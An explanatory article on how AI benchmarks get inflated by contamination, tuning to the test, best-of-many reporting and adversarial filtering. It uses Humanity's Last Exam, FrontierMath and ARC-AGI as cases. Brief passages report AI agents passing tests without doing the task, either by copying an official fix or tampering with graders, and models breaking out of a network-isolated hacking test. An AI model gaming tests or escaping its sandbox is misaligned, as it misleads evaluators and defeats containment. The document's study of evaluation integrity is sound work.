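# Adversarially designed AI benchmarks and the problem of teaching to the test

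## What a benchmark measures and what teaching to the test does to it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators take the scores as evidence of what the model can do or how well it behaves. Teaching to the test, a term from schools, means preparation that raises the score more than the ability the score is meant to measure. Adversarially designed benchmarks are built with an opponent in mind, though their builders differ over who or what the opponent is.

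### How a score comes about

In GSM8K, for example, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, each test item pairs a problem with a reference answer. The harness, the software that runs the model through the test, sends the model the problem with instructions, picks the final number out of the reply and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns one point, anything else earns none, and the score is the average over all items. Programming benchmarks replace the reference answer with grading tests, short programs that run the model's code and check what it does. When the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the harness also supplies the tools and memory and sets the time limit.

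*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 81.3% scored answers by exact matching, alone or with other methods. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had little help in judging whether a difference in scores was due to chance.

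A benchmark score depends on more than the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists four other factors: the harness, the effort spent on drawing out the model's best answers, the choice of items, and whether those items were in the training data. Leaderboards mostly publish the model and the score. In an audit of published evaluations, 13% of documents reported the effort spent on drawing out answers, but this figure is rough because the people coding the documents often disagreed.

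### From the score to the ability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics because that determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance. The answers to GSM8K are already known, so a system's answers are useful only as evidence of that ability. The benchmark's items are a sample from the far larger set of problems that somebody could have written, and the score is useful to the extent that success on the sample predicts success on the rest. An opinion poll also relies on a sample, and it would no longer reflect the electorate if one campaign learned which thousand voters the pollster was going to call and canvassed only those.

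Suppose a model can solve 60% of the kind of problems a benchmark contains, so it scores about 60% on items it has not seen. If a quarter of the items were in its training data and it recalls all of them, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%. A model that can solve 70% of these problems without having seen them has the same expected score, so distinguishing the two requires new items or knowledge of the training data. This is why machine learning has a long-standing rule that developers keep a held-out set of test items that they don't use in training.

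A test's questions can be an unrepresentative sample even when no one has prepared for the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high AIME score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with large, awkward numbers.

A benchmark has construct validity if its score measures the ability or trait in its name. Psychologists developed the concept for things like personality, which no instrument measures directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies two of their checks: tests of the same thing should rank models similarly, and tests of different things should rank them less similarly. Across 56 benchmarks and 53 models, safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. Tests of different capabilities, such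 as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well with each other as with tests of their own kind. The accuracy score on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, tracked tests of reasoning more closely than other tests of bias, and it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. Different but equally sensible definitions of "bias" could explain weak agreement between bias tests, but they less easily explain why BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning tests more closely.

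So the link between score and ability can be weak even before anyone has tuned a model to the test. Teaching to the test weakens it further, and unevenly, because it most inflates the scores of models whose developers tried hardest to raise them.

### Teaching to the test in schools

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, stated the general problem as a law in the 1970s. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. Most people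 thought this was scandalous, but they were still debating whether contractors should be allowed to drill pupils on similar items from other tests. AI developers now disagree in much the same way about practice material that imitates a benchmark.

The economist Charles Goodhart reached a related conclusion about British monetary policy in 1975. As *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reports it, a statistical regularity that people have observed tends to break down once they try to use it for control. The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later rewording. For a benchmark, the regularity is that more capable models score higher. This may fail among models tuned for the test, even if it holds well among models that were not.

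Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, measured the effect in a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. The district published each school's results on a scale where 3.7 is the national midpoint for third-graders in spring and 0.1 is one month of schooling. In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in third-grade mathematics. The district then switched to a different commercial multiple-choice test, and the median fell to 3.7. By 1990 it had climbed back to about 4.3. That year the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median was 3.83, roughly four months below its level when the old test still counted.

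Newer and harder national norms explain part of the fall when the test changed. They cannot explain the drop on the old test, because the researchers used the same test and norms both times. The schools' ethnic make-up had also changed very little on average. Some pupils also sat a parallel form of the new test, with different items, and did about as well as on the official one (4.8 against 4.9 in mathematics). This makes it unlikely that the drop came from low motivation on a test that did not count, or from drilling on the exact items, although extra practice could have hidden some loss. What the schools taught seems to have carried over to new items of the same kind, but much less to another test of the same subject.

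The reading results were less clear. The median fell by eight months when the test changed and hardly recovered, and in 1990 the median school did no worse on the old test than on the new one. The study covers one grade in one district, but researchers use a very similar design when they write a new replica of an old AI benchmark and compare scores on the two.

### Four ways to a higher score

An AI model's score can rise without the ability in four ways.

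- Test items, or close variants of them, get into the training data, which is contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu that answered one problem from the coding test HumanEval and then wrote out the next four word for word, down to a typing error in the original.
- Developers tune a model towards a benchmark's format or distribution without training on its items, a practice called benchmaxxing. Many coding agents lose marks, according to the same paper, when small changes to familiar tasks require something as minor as lower-case filenames.
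- Developers try many versions of a model and report the best. Kearns mentions selective reporting of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes.
- The model passes without doing the task. An agent with a bug to repair finds the official repair in the project's version history and copies it.

Picking the best of many attempts is easy to underrate because it requires no change to any model. If ten equally able versions each have a 70% chance of answering any item correctly on a 100-item test, and the items are independent, the standard error of one score is about 4.6 points. The best of the ten will score about 77% on average. A developer who publishes that score is reporting a true result, but about seven points of it come from luck.

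An agent can pass a benchmark without doing the task in two ways, and Angulo and colleagues are right to distinguish them. It can find the answer, or it can tamper with the grader, which gives it no new information and changes only how the grader treats the answer it already has. Sealing off the test machine helps against the search for answers, while tampering calls for a better grader.

### Basic defences, and what "adversarial" can mean

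Canary strings are unique strings that builders put in benchmark files so that developers can filter out any document containing one from their training data. The practice spread from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark released in 2022, and it works only if developers choose to filter. GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the BIG-bench string, according to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and Google filters by the text of test questions instead. Blog posts about benchmarks also contain the string, so a model that can recite it may not have trained on any test items.

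A private set is a held-out set that its owners never publish. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that the US standards agency NIST launched a programme of tests on such blind data in 2026. Refreshing means replacing old items on a schedule with ones newer than the tested models' training data.

People call all sorts of tests adversarial, and the word changes its meaning with the opponent.

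| Opponent | What the builders do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses of current models | Keep, or ask people to write, items that chosen models get wrong | Later models can train on the published items |
| Memorisation and shortcuts | Change names, numbers and wording, or make every puzzle new | An agent can find the answer during the test |
| Developers who optimise for the test | Hide the items, replace them, limit the number of submissions | Developers can train on look-alike items |
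| Agents that attack the grader | Isolate the test machine, read the agent's transcripts, harden the grading tests | Memorised answers still earn full marks |

Keeping a test set private stops only the leak of the items themselves, according to Angulo and colleagues, who classify the ways answers reach a model by the defence each one defeats. A private exam in clinical genomics may draw on published case reports that are in ordinary web crawls. A new item may require the model to predict which gene causes a disease when the discovery was published before the model's training ended. New items may also follow an old template, in which case a model can do well until someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. An agent with web access may look up the answer during the test, which no care over training data can prevent. Cutting the network connection prevents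 it unless the agent can break out, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability.

This argument describes mechanisms without estimating how much each one adds to real scores. It does show that knowing the test set is private settles only one of several questions about a score.

### The case for building tests against an opponent

Ordinary tests become less useful as models improve. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, report that models came to match or beat human scores on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. When the builders of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked researchers for new tasks in 2019, they had to leave out most of the submissions because the language model BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human crowdworkers.

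A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation on 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's estimated error to get R, then computed an index S = exp(−R²), which is 1 for a tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its error. They count an S of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

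The "nearly half" figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items rather than the number itself. On a 1,000-item test with a leader at 90%, a spread of almost five points among the top five therefore counts as high saturation, while the ordinary formula would require a spread of less than one point. When they switched to the ordinary count, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. Their four private benchmarks were about as saturated as the 56 public ones, but four is too few for a firm conclusion.

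Ordinary tests also reward models for using surface cues. Bowman and Dahl point out that crowdsourced items are heavily weighted toward repetitive and easy cases, and that systems at the top of the leaderboards have failed badly on simple examples of the skill being tested. Deliberately removing surface cues from a test leaves a model fewer shortcuts.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures. A model that does something dangerous once in a thousand requests has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 random requests without a failure. Small differences near the ceiling are also hard to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items can distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but that distinguishing 98% from 98.1%, which is the same one-in-twenty reduction in errors, takes a hundred times as many. That is probably too many, since scores vary less near the ceiling and the textbook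 formula for two independent samples gives about twelve times. Even that would mean writing and checking tens of thousands of items. A builder who looks for failures can concentrate the items where failures are likely.

The strongest consideration comes from Campbell and Goodhart. Once scores help sell models, somebody will prepare for the test, so a benchmark that is sound only while nobody prepares for it will soon stop being sound.

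Bowman and Dahl accept most of these complaints about ordinary tests but reject one popular remedy, adversarial filtering, which keeps only the candidate items that one or more chosen models get wrong. Filtering can remove all the items that test a skill the chosen models have already mastered, even though the task still requires that skill. It also lets a new model rank higher by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the filter didn't select the items that would reveal them.

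## Keeping only the questions that models fail: Adversarial NLI and Humanity's Last Exam

Language researchers were quickly adopting adversarial filtering when Bowman and Dahl objected to it. Researchers used models to choose questions in two main ways. In model-in-the-loop writing, people write questions while a live model answers them, and submit the ones it gets wrong. In the other method, researchers run a filtering algorithm over a pool of finished questions.

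### Writing against a live model

Researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) in 2020. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing scores about 33%.

Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradicts", and wrote a statement that fit the label. A model immediately tried to predict the label. If the model was right, the writer tried again. If it was wrong, other people checked the label, and the statement entered the dataset if they agreed with the writer.

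The builders ran three rounds. The opponent was Google's BERT-Large in the first and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*). For each new round, the builders trained the opponent on the items from earlier rounds and on two older NLI datasets, so a trick that had worked in the first round was less likely to work in the second.

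Dynabench, which Facebook also launched in 2020, turned this procedure into an ongoing online platform. People could try to fool current models at several tasks, and the organisers could start a new round once models had caught up.

The items also served as training data, with mixed results. Phang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on such items got better at other adversarial datasets but worse at data from new domains. In another experiment, models improved after many rounds.

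General-purpose language models soon replaced single-task models like RoBERTa, and leading developers no longer compete on ANLI. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, took over Dynabench.

### Filtering a finished pool

AFLite is the best-known filtering algorithm. It requires an adversary model and a dataset with a fixed set of possible answers.

1. Train the opponent briefly on a small part of the data, then use it to convert every item into a list of numbers, called a representation.
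2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on the representations in one part and have it predict the answers in the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of classifiers that got it right, counting only those that did not train on it.
4. Remove the most predictable items above a chosen threshold, and repeat until a round finds few left to remove.

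A very simple classifier should succeed only if the answer is easy to read off the representation. In a crowdsourced NLI dataset, for example, the word "not" may give away a contradiction. But a strong adversary model's representation also reflects real skill at the task. AFLite then removes items the model can answer through that skill along with items it can answer from cues, which causes the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl criticized.

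Filtered tests did not stay hard. SWAG, a 2018 test of everyday common sense, used an early form of filtering, and its builders replaced it a year later with HellaSwag, which they filtered using stronger models. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report listed GPT-4's scores as 95.3% on HellaSwag and 87.5% on WinoGrande, the test for which AFLite was invented. Other test builders kept the basic idea, including the writers of TruthfulQA, who filtered their questions against GPT-3.

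### How a filter treats equally able models

Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are independent. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 500 items that A fails, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores about 50%, although the two models are equally able. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores.

If A and B made exactly the same mistakes, both would score zero and the comparison would be fair. Real models' mistakes partly overlap, and the size of the distortion depends on how much. This is why Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering rewards a model for making different mistakes from the model used to filter the questions. A developer could exploit this by avoiding that model's training data.

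Phang and colleagues tested how much this matters with 18 models and four datasets. They ran AFLite with each model in turn to remove the easy items from the test portion, then scored all 18 models on what was left. Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for nearly all of them. On MNLI, an NLI dataset where most of the models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest one.

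The rankings, however, changed with the choice of opponent. A model built on the same pretrained network as the opponent typically fell several places, and no model rose when it served as its own opponent. The researchers trained the tested copies separately from the copies used for filtering, so the penalty reflected the model's general tendencies, not just those of one trained copy.

Some of the reshuffling is less worrying because it could be due to chance. On the two NLI datasets, the strongest filters left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. But chance doesn't explain why the opponent kept falling in the rankings.

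ANLI shows a similar pattern, though with less evidence. When Phang and colleagues trained models on ordinary NLI data and tested them on ANLI's second and third rounds, most scored at about chance. RoBERTa-Large, the model that the question writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance. Questions that are only too hard should reduce a model to chance, so a score well below that suggests the writers had collected this model's particular mistakes. Only two of the 18 models tested had been used as opponents in building such datasets, and Phang and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion about model-in-the-loop writing.

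### Three replies to the fairness problem

Phang and colleagues would keep adversarial tests, but they recommend scoring a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the models that helped to build it. They also suggest filtering with several different models at once. This treats the models used in the filter more equally but still gives other models an advantage. In the example above, keeping only the items that both A and B fail leaves about 250, on which both score zero. A third model of the same ability, with independent errors, would score about 50% and appear far ahead of both.

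Bowman and Dahl suggest keeping an ordinary benchmark for everyday use and holding occasional adversarial competitions, in which people try to defeat each of several systems and the organisers compare how hard that was. This would correctly show that A and B are equally hard to beat, since each fails half of what people write and a writer would need about two attempts to beat either one. It would cost much more than a fixed test.

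To address the unfairness of filtering questions against current models, Dynabench kept collecting new rounds against newer ones. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2023) analyses this approach mathematically. In its simpler setting, which resembles Dynabench's practice, people collect the current model's errors, developers fit a new model using those errors, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that models improve at first but that progress can stall after only three rounds. Wrong or disputed labels worsen the problem. A more elaborate design, in which rounds of collection and training depend on one another in a hierarchy, guarantees strictly more progress but is much more complicated to run.

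The stalling result shows only that progress can stall, so a particular benchmark could do better than these guarantees. The theory gives a reason not to expect endless progress from endless rounds, but it is about how good the trained models become and doesn't settle whether a filtered test ranks models fairly.

### Humanity's Last Exam, from submission to final set

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applied model-in-the-loop writing to expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI launched it in January 2025. By then, models had passed 90% on MMLU, which had been the standard test of academic knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

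Each question had to have a short, checkable answer that was hard to find with a web search. One published question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, and 24% are multiple-choice.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe a filter that each question had to pass before a contributor could submit it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried every question, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model that tried it got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. If a model reached the right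 answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by adding answer choices.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that models would fail, and the models failed about 13,000. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed these in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers picked from the questions rated good or outstanding. That left about 6,000 candidates, which the organisers used to make a public set of 2,500 and a private held-out set.

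The private set is meant to detect overfitting. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably benefited from their publication. The organisers later drew on thousands of late submissions for a second private set.

After release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search. They checked these by hand and removed the ones that were easy to look up, but scores hardly changed.

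### What the scores mean

The filter had removed nearly everything its own models could answer, so low scores at release were partly built in.

| Model | Part of the filter? | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 8.5% (text questions only) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No, released later | 7.8% |
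| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, released later | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No, released later | 25.3% |

The models used to filter the questions score above zero because their answers vary between runs and they can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The comparison between o1 and DeepSeek R1 is a small instance of the A-and-B problem. R1 was the only one of the five models tested at release that wasn't used to filter the questions, and it scored slightly higher than o1. The gap is well within the margin of error, and R1's score excludes the questions with images, so we can't tell from the table which model was better. The rise from o1's 8.0% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 21.6% isn't purely progress either, since an equally able model with different weaknesses would also have beaten o1 here.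 The organisers list the later models separately for a different reason, which is that their developers had access to the public questions.

Later gains are easier to interpret, because the models being compared all came after the filter. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best score by 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. At launch the organisers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was only slightly too optimistic.

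*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives 46.9%, scored by Claude Opus 4.7, as the best result without tools in November 2026. Opus 4.7 is an older model and its score is below February's record, so the figure probably understates what the newest models can do.

### How a filter collects wrong answer keys

A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter.

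Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys. The models "fail" all 50, along with 20% of the 950 sound questions (190). The filtered set then contains 240 questions, of which 50 (21%) have wrong answer keys, compared with 5% of the original pool.

The result depends heavily on how good the filter models are. With the same 50 wrong keys:

| Share of sound questions the models fail | Share of the filtered set with wrong keys |
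|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

So a filter does more damage the better the models already are at the subject. Phang and colleagues found a trend in this direction. In the two NLI datasets they used, five crowdworkers had labelled each test item. The stronger the filtering model, the less the crowdworkers had agreed on the items that survived. Low agreement can mean that an item is mislabelled, ambiguous or difficult, and the researchers could not tell which. Filtering with several models would not help, because all of them tended to select disputed items.

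HLE's filter let through about 19% of attempts, close to the 24% in the worked example. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of these passed the filter, about 16% of the 13,000 surviving questions would have had wrong keys. This is only an illustration, since contributors could try several versions of one question and reviewers then rejected most of the 13,000. But it shows that the problem could be serious even if contributors made few mistakes.

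Expert review was the main protection, but reviewers mainly checked whether a question met the guidelines. Many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every step of a solution.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using AI-assisted literature searches and human review. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were misleading or conflicted with published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

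Before release, the organisers had hired students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, corrected or removed questions with the kinds of problems this revealed, and then repeated the exercise on another 200. From this they estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Question writers took part in the discussions that settled whether their own questions were wrong, which may have lowered the estimate.

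In response to FutureHouse, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI commissioned a review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When they counted a question as wrong if any reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, near FutureHouse's result. They argue that a single reviewer often misses something, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer. Some questions also draw on contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm.

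This is a fair explanation of the gap between the two figures, but by the organisers' own count, nearly one answer in five in those subjects is still open to dispute. The test also requires answers to be easy to verify, so an answer that outsiders can't confirm is a weakness.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used outside experts and repeated attempts by several AI models, and its own specialists made the final decisions. It accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. It could neither confirm nor fix the remaining 689.

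Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scoring, so this does not mean that only 668 questions were sound. The scores give a better estimate of how many were flawed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and about 10 points on all the text questions together. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the text questions. The same calculation for the other six models in the results gives between 24% and 29%.

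One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, and the main model accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the word is under each model. The question was how often the main model accepts the word when the two models are identical. The official answer was slightly less than always, because rounding differs between computer operations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, the theoretical answer. A model that gave that answer would originally have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter. But rounding can matter on real hardware, so it can be hard to tell whether the original answer was an error or the question was unclear.

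The gains may be inflated. AI models helped identify the faulty questions and propose repairs, so the revised answers may lean towards what models tend to say. Alibaba also makes two of the tested models. The listed one, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained about 8 points, no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

Wrong answer keys had lowered every model's score by about 8 to 12 points, but correcting them barely changed the ranking. All seven listed models kept their order on the full set of text questions, apart from a tie that the revision broke. The errors therefore matter less for choosing between models than for judging how far AI is from expert level, because even a perfect model would lose marks on every question with a wrong key. Live Science reports that human experts score about 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with experts disputing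 15% of the test's answers.

The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the limit that these errors impose.

### FrontierMath: hard questions without a filter

A benchmark can be hard without using models to filter its questions. ARC-AGI's puzzles are meant to be easy for people but unfamiliar to models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, paid mathematicians to write original problems for FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. The model can run Python code as it works and submits a short program that returns the answer, which the test harness checks automatically.

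This benchmark turned out to have at least as many errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives the share of problems with errors as 42%.

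| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 42% is not directly comparable with the figures for HLE because it counts every problem that Epoch corrected or removed, and some of the errors may have been too small to affect a score. The May figure of about a third, for errors Epoch called fatal, is probably more comparable, and it is still higher than any of the audits found for HLE.

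FrontierMath therefore weakens the case for blaming HLE's errors on its filter. Questions at the edge of human knowledge are hard to write correctly and hard to check, however they are selected. The arithmetic of the worked example still holds, so the filter must have raised HLE's error rate somewhat. To measure the increase, researchers would have to audit a sample of the questions the filter rejected and compare their error rate with HLE's.

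Both cases also suggest that filtering is useful after a test is finished. Once models can solve most of the sound problems in a benchmark, the questions they still fail are a good place to look for mistakes. Filtering as in the last row of the table of wrong keys would therefore help in choosing which questions to check, although it would produce a poor test.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the corrected version and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 early that year. Corrected answers can explain only part of this jump. Even if Opus 4.5 had solved four of the original 50 problems and then gained credit for all 12 corrected ones, it would have had 16 of the remaining 43, or 37%.

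### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and most of the mathematicians who wrote its problems seem not to have known. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but first disclosed OpenAI's support in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* objected that contributors had believed the problems and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. The post also included a second-hand claim that OpenAI was using the problems to check models during development.

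Epoch AI confirmed much of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and had asked for this before the November announcement. But the contract didn't stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work.

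Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this, it could still have gained an advantage in other ways, such as by using scores on the real test to pick the best of many versions of a model. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score but said that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

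Holding back 50 solutions is a sensible but partial defence. It prevents OpenAI from training on Epoch's answers to those problems, but a company that has the problems can still hire mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar ones.

In November 2026 Epoch's page still listed OpenAI as having exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Despite that access, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 13 points below Claude Fable 5 on Tier 4 in the June results. We can infer little from this about whether access had helped o3 eighteen months earlier, when scores were much lower and a few extra problems would have made more difference to the headline result.

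## ARC-AGI: puzzles built so that preparation should not help

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). He gave each puzzle its own rule so that practising on some would be little help with the rest.

A puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to drop every shape as if by gravity, or to erase all but the largest. The test-taker must work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid.

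*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody should be able to prepare for any of the tasks in advance. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and three examples are too few for the usual kind of machine learning, which needs thousands. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children typically have before the age of four. It includes simple arithmetic and the ideas that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. A model trained on much of the internet should therefore have no advantage in knowledge.

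Ordinary people can solve the puzzles. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. When a model fails a puzzle that an untrained person solves in half a minute, neither obscure subject matter nor a filter like the one behind Humanity's Last Exam can explain the failure.

Chollet designed the test around a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program that beats every human at Go is very skilled, but this is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, since the program may have needed millions of practice games to become that good.

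### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Ordinary language models made little progress as they grew larger, and they still did poorly in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The first general-purpose models to do well were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering.

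The foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop to run the competitions, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, and the average time people needed rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them solved.

ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The foundation sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models over the internet, so an AI company could in principle record them. The foundation keeps the fully private tasks for its competition, where entries run offline.

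The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the fully private tasks. Commercial models, which used far more computing power, improved faster. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both versions, as Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

### How developers can overfit to puzzles they have never seen

Even when the test puzzles are private, a developer can train on look-alikes. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to do this:

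1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. Have the model try to solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, if necessary until there are millions of puzzles.

Suppose each rule combines three steps from 50 basic operations. That gives 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible sequences, and a developer with a million generated puzzles could cover each about eight times. This would be benchmaxxing rather than contamination, because every private puzzle would still have a unique, unpublished rule, but the model would have practised that rule or a close relative.

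The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store each colour as a digit, and the prompt contained only the digits, with no mention of ARC or of which digit stood for which colour. The model's reasoning nevertheless included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The official ARC display uses those same colours for 3 and 6.

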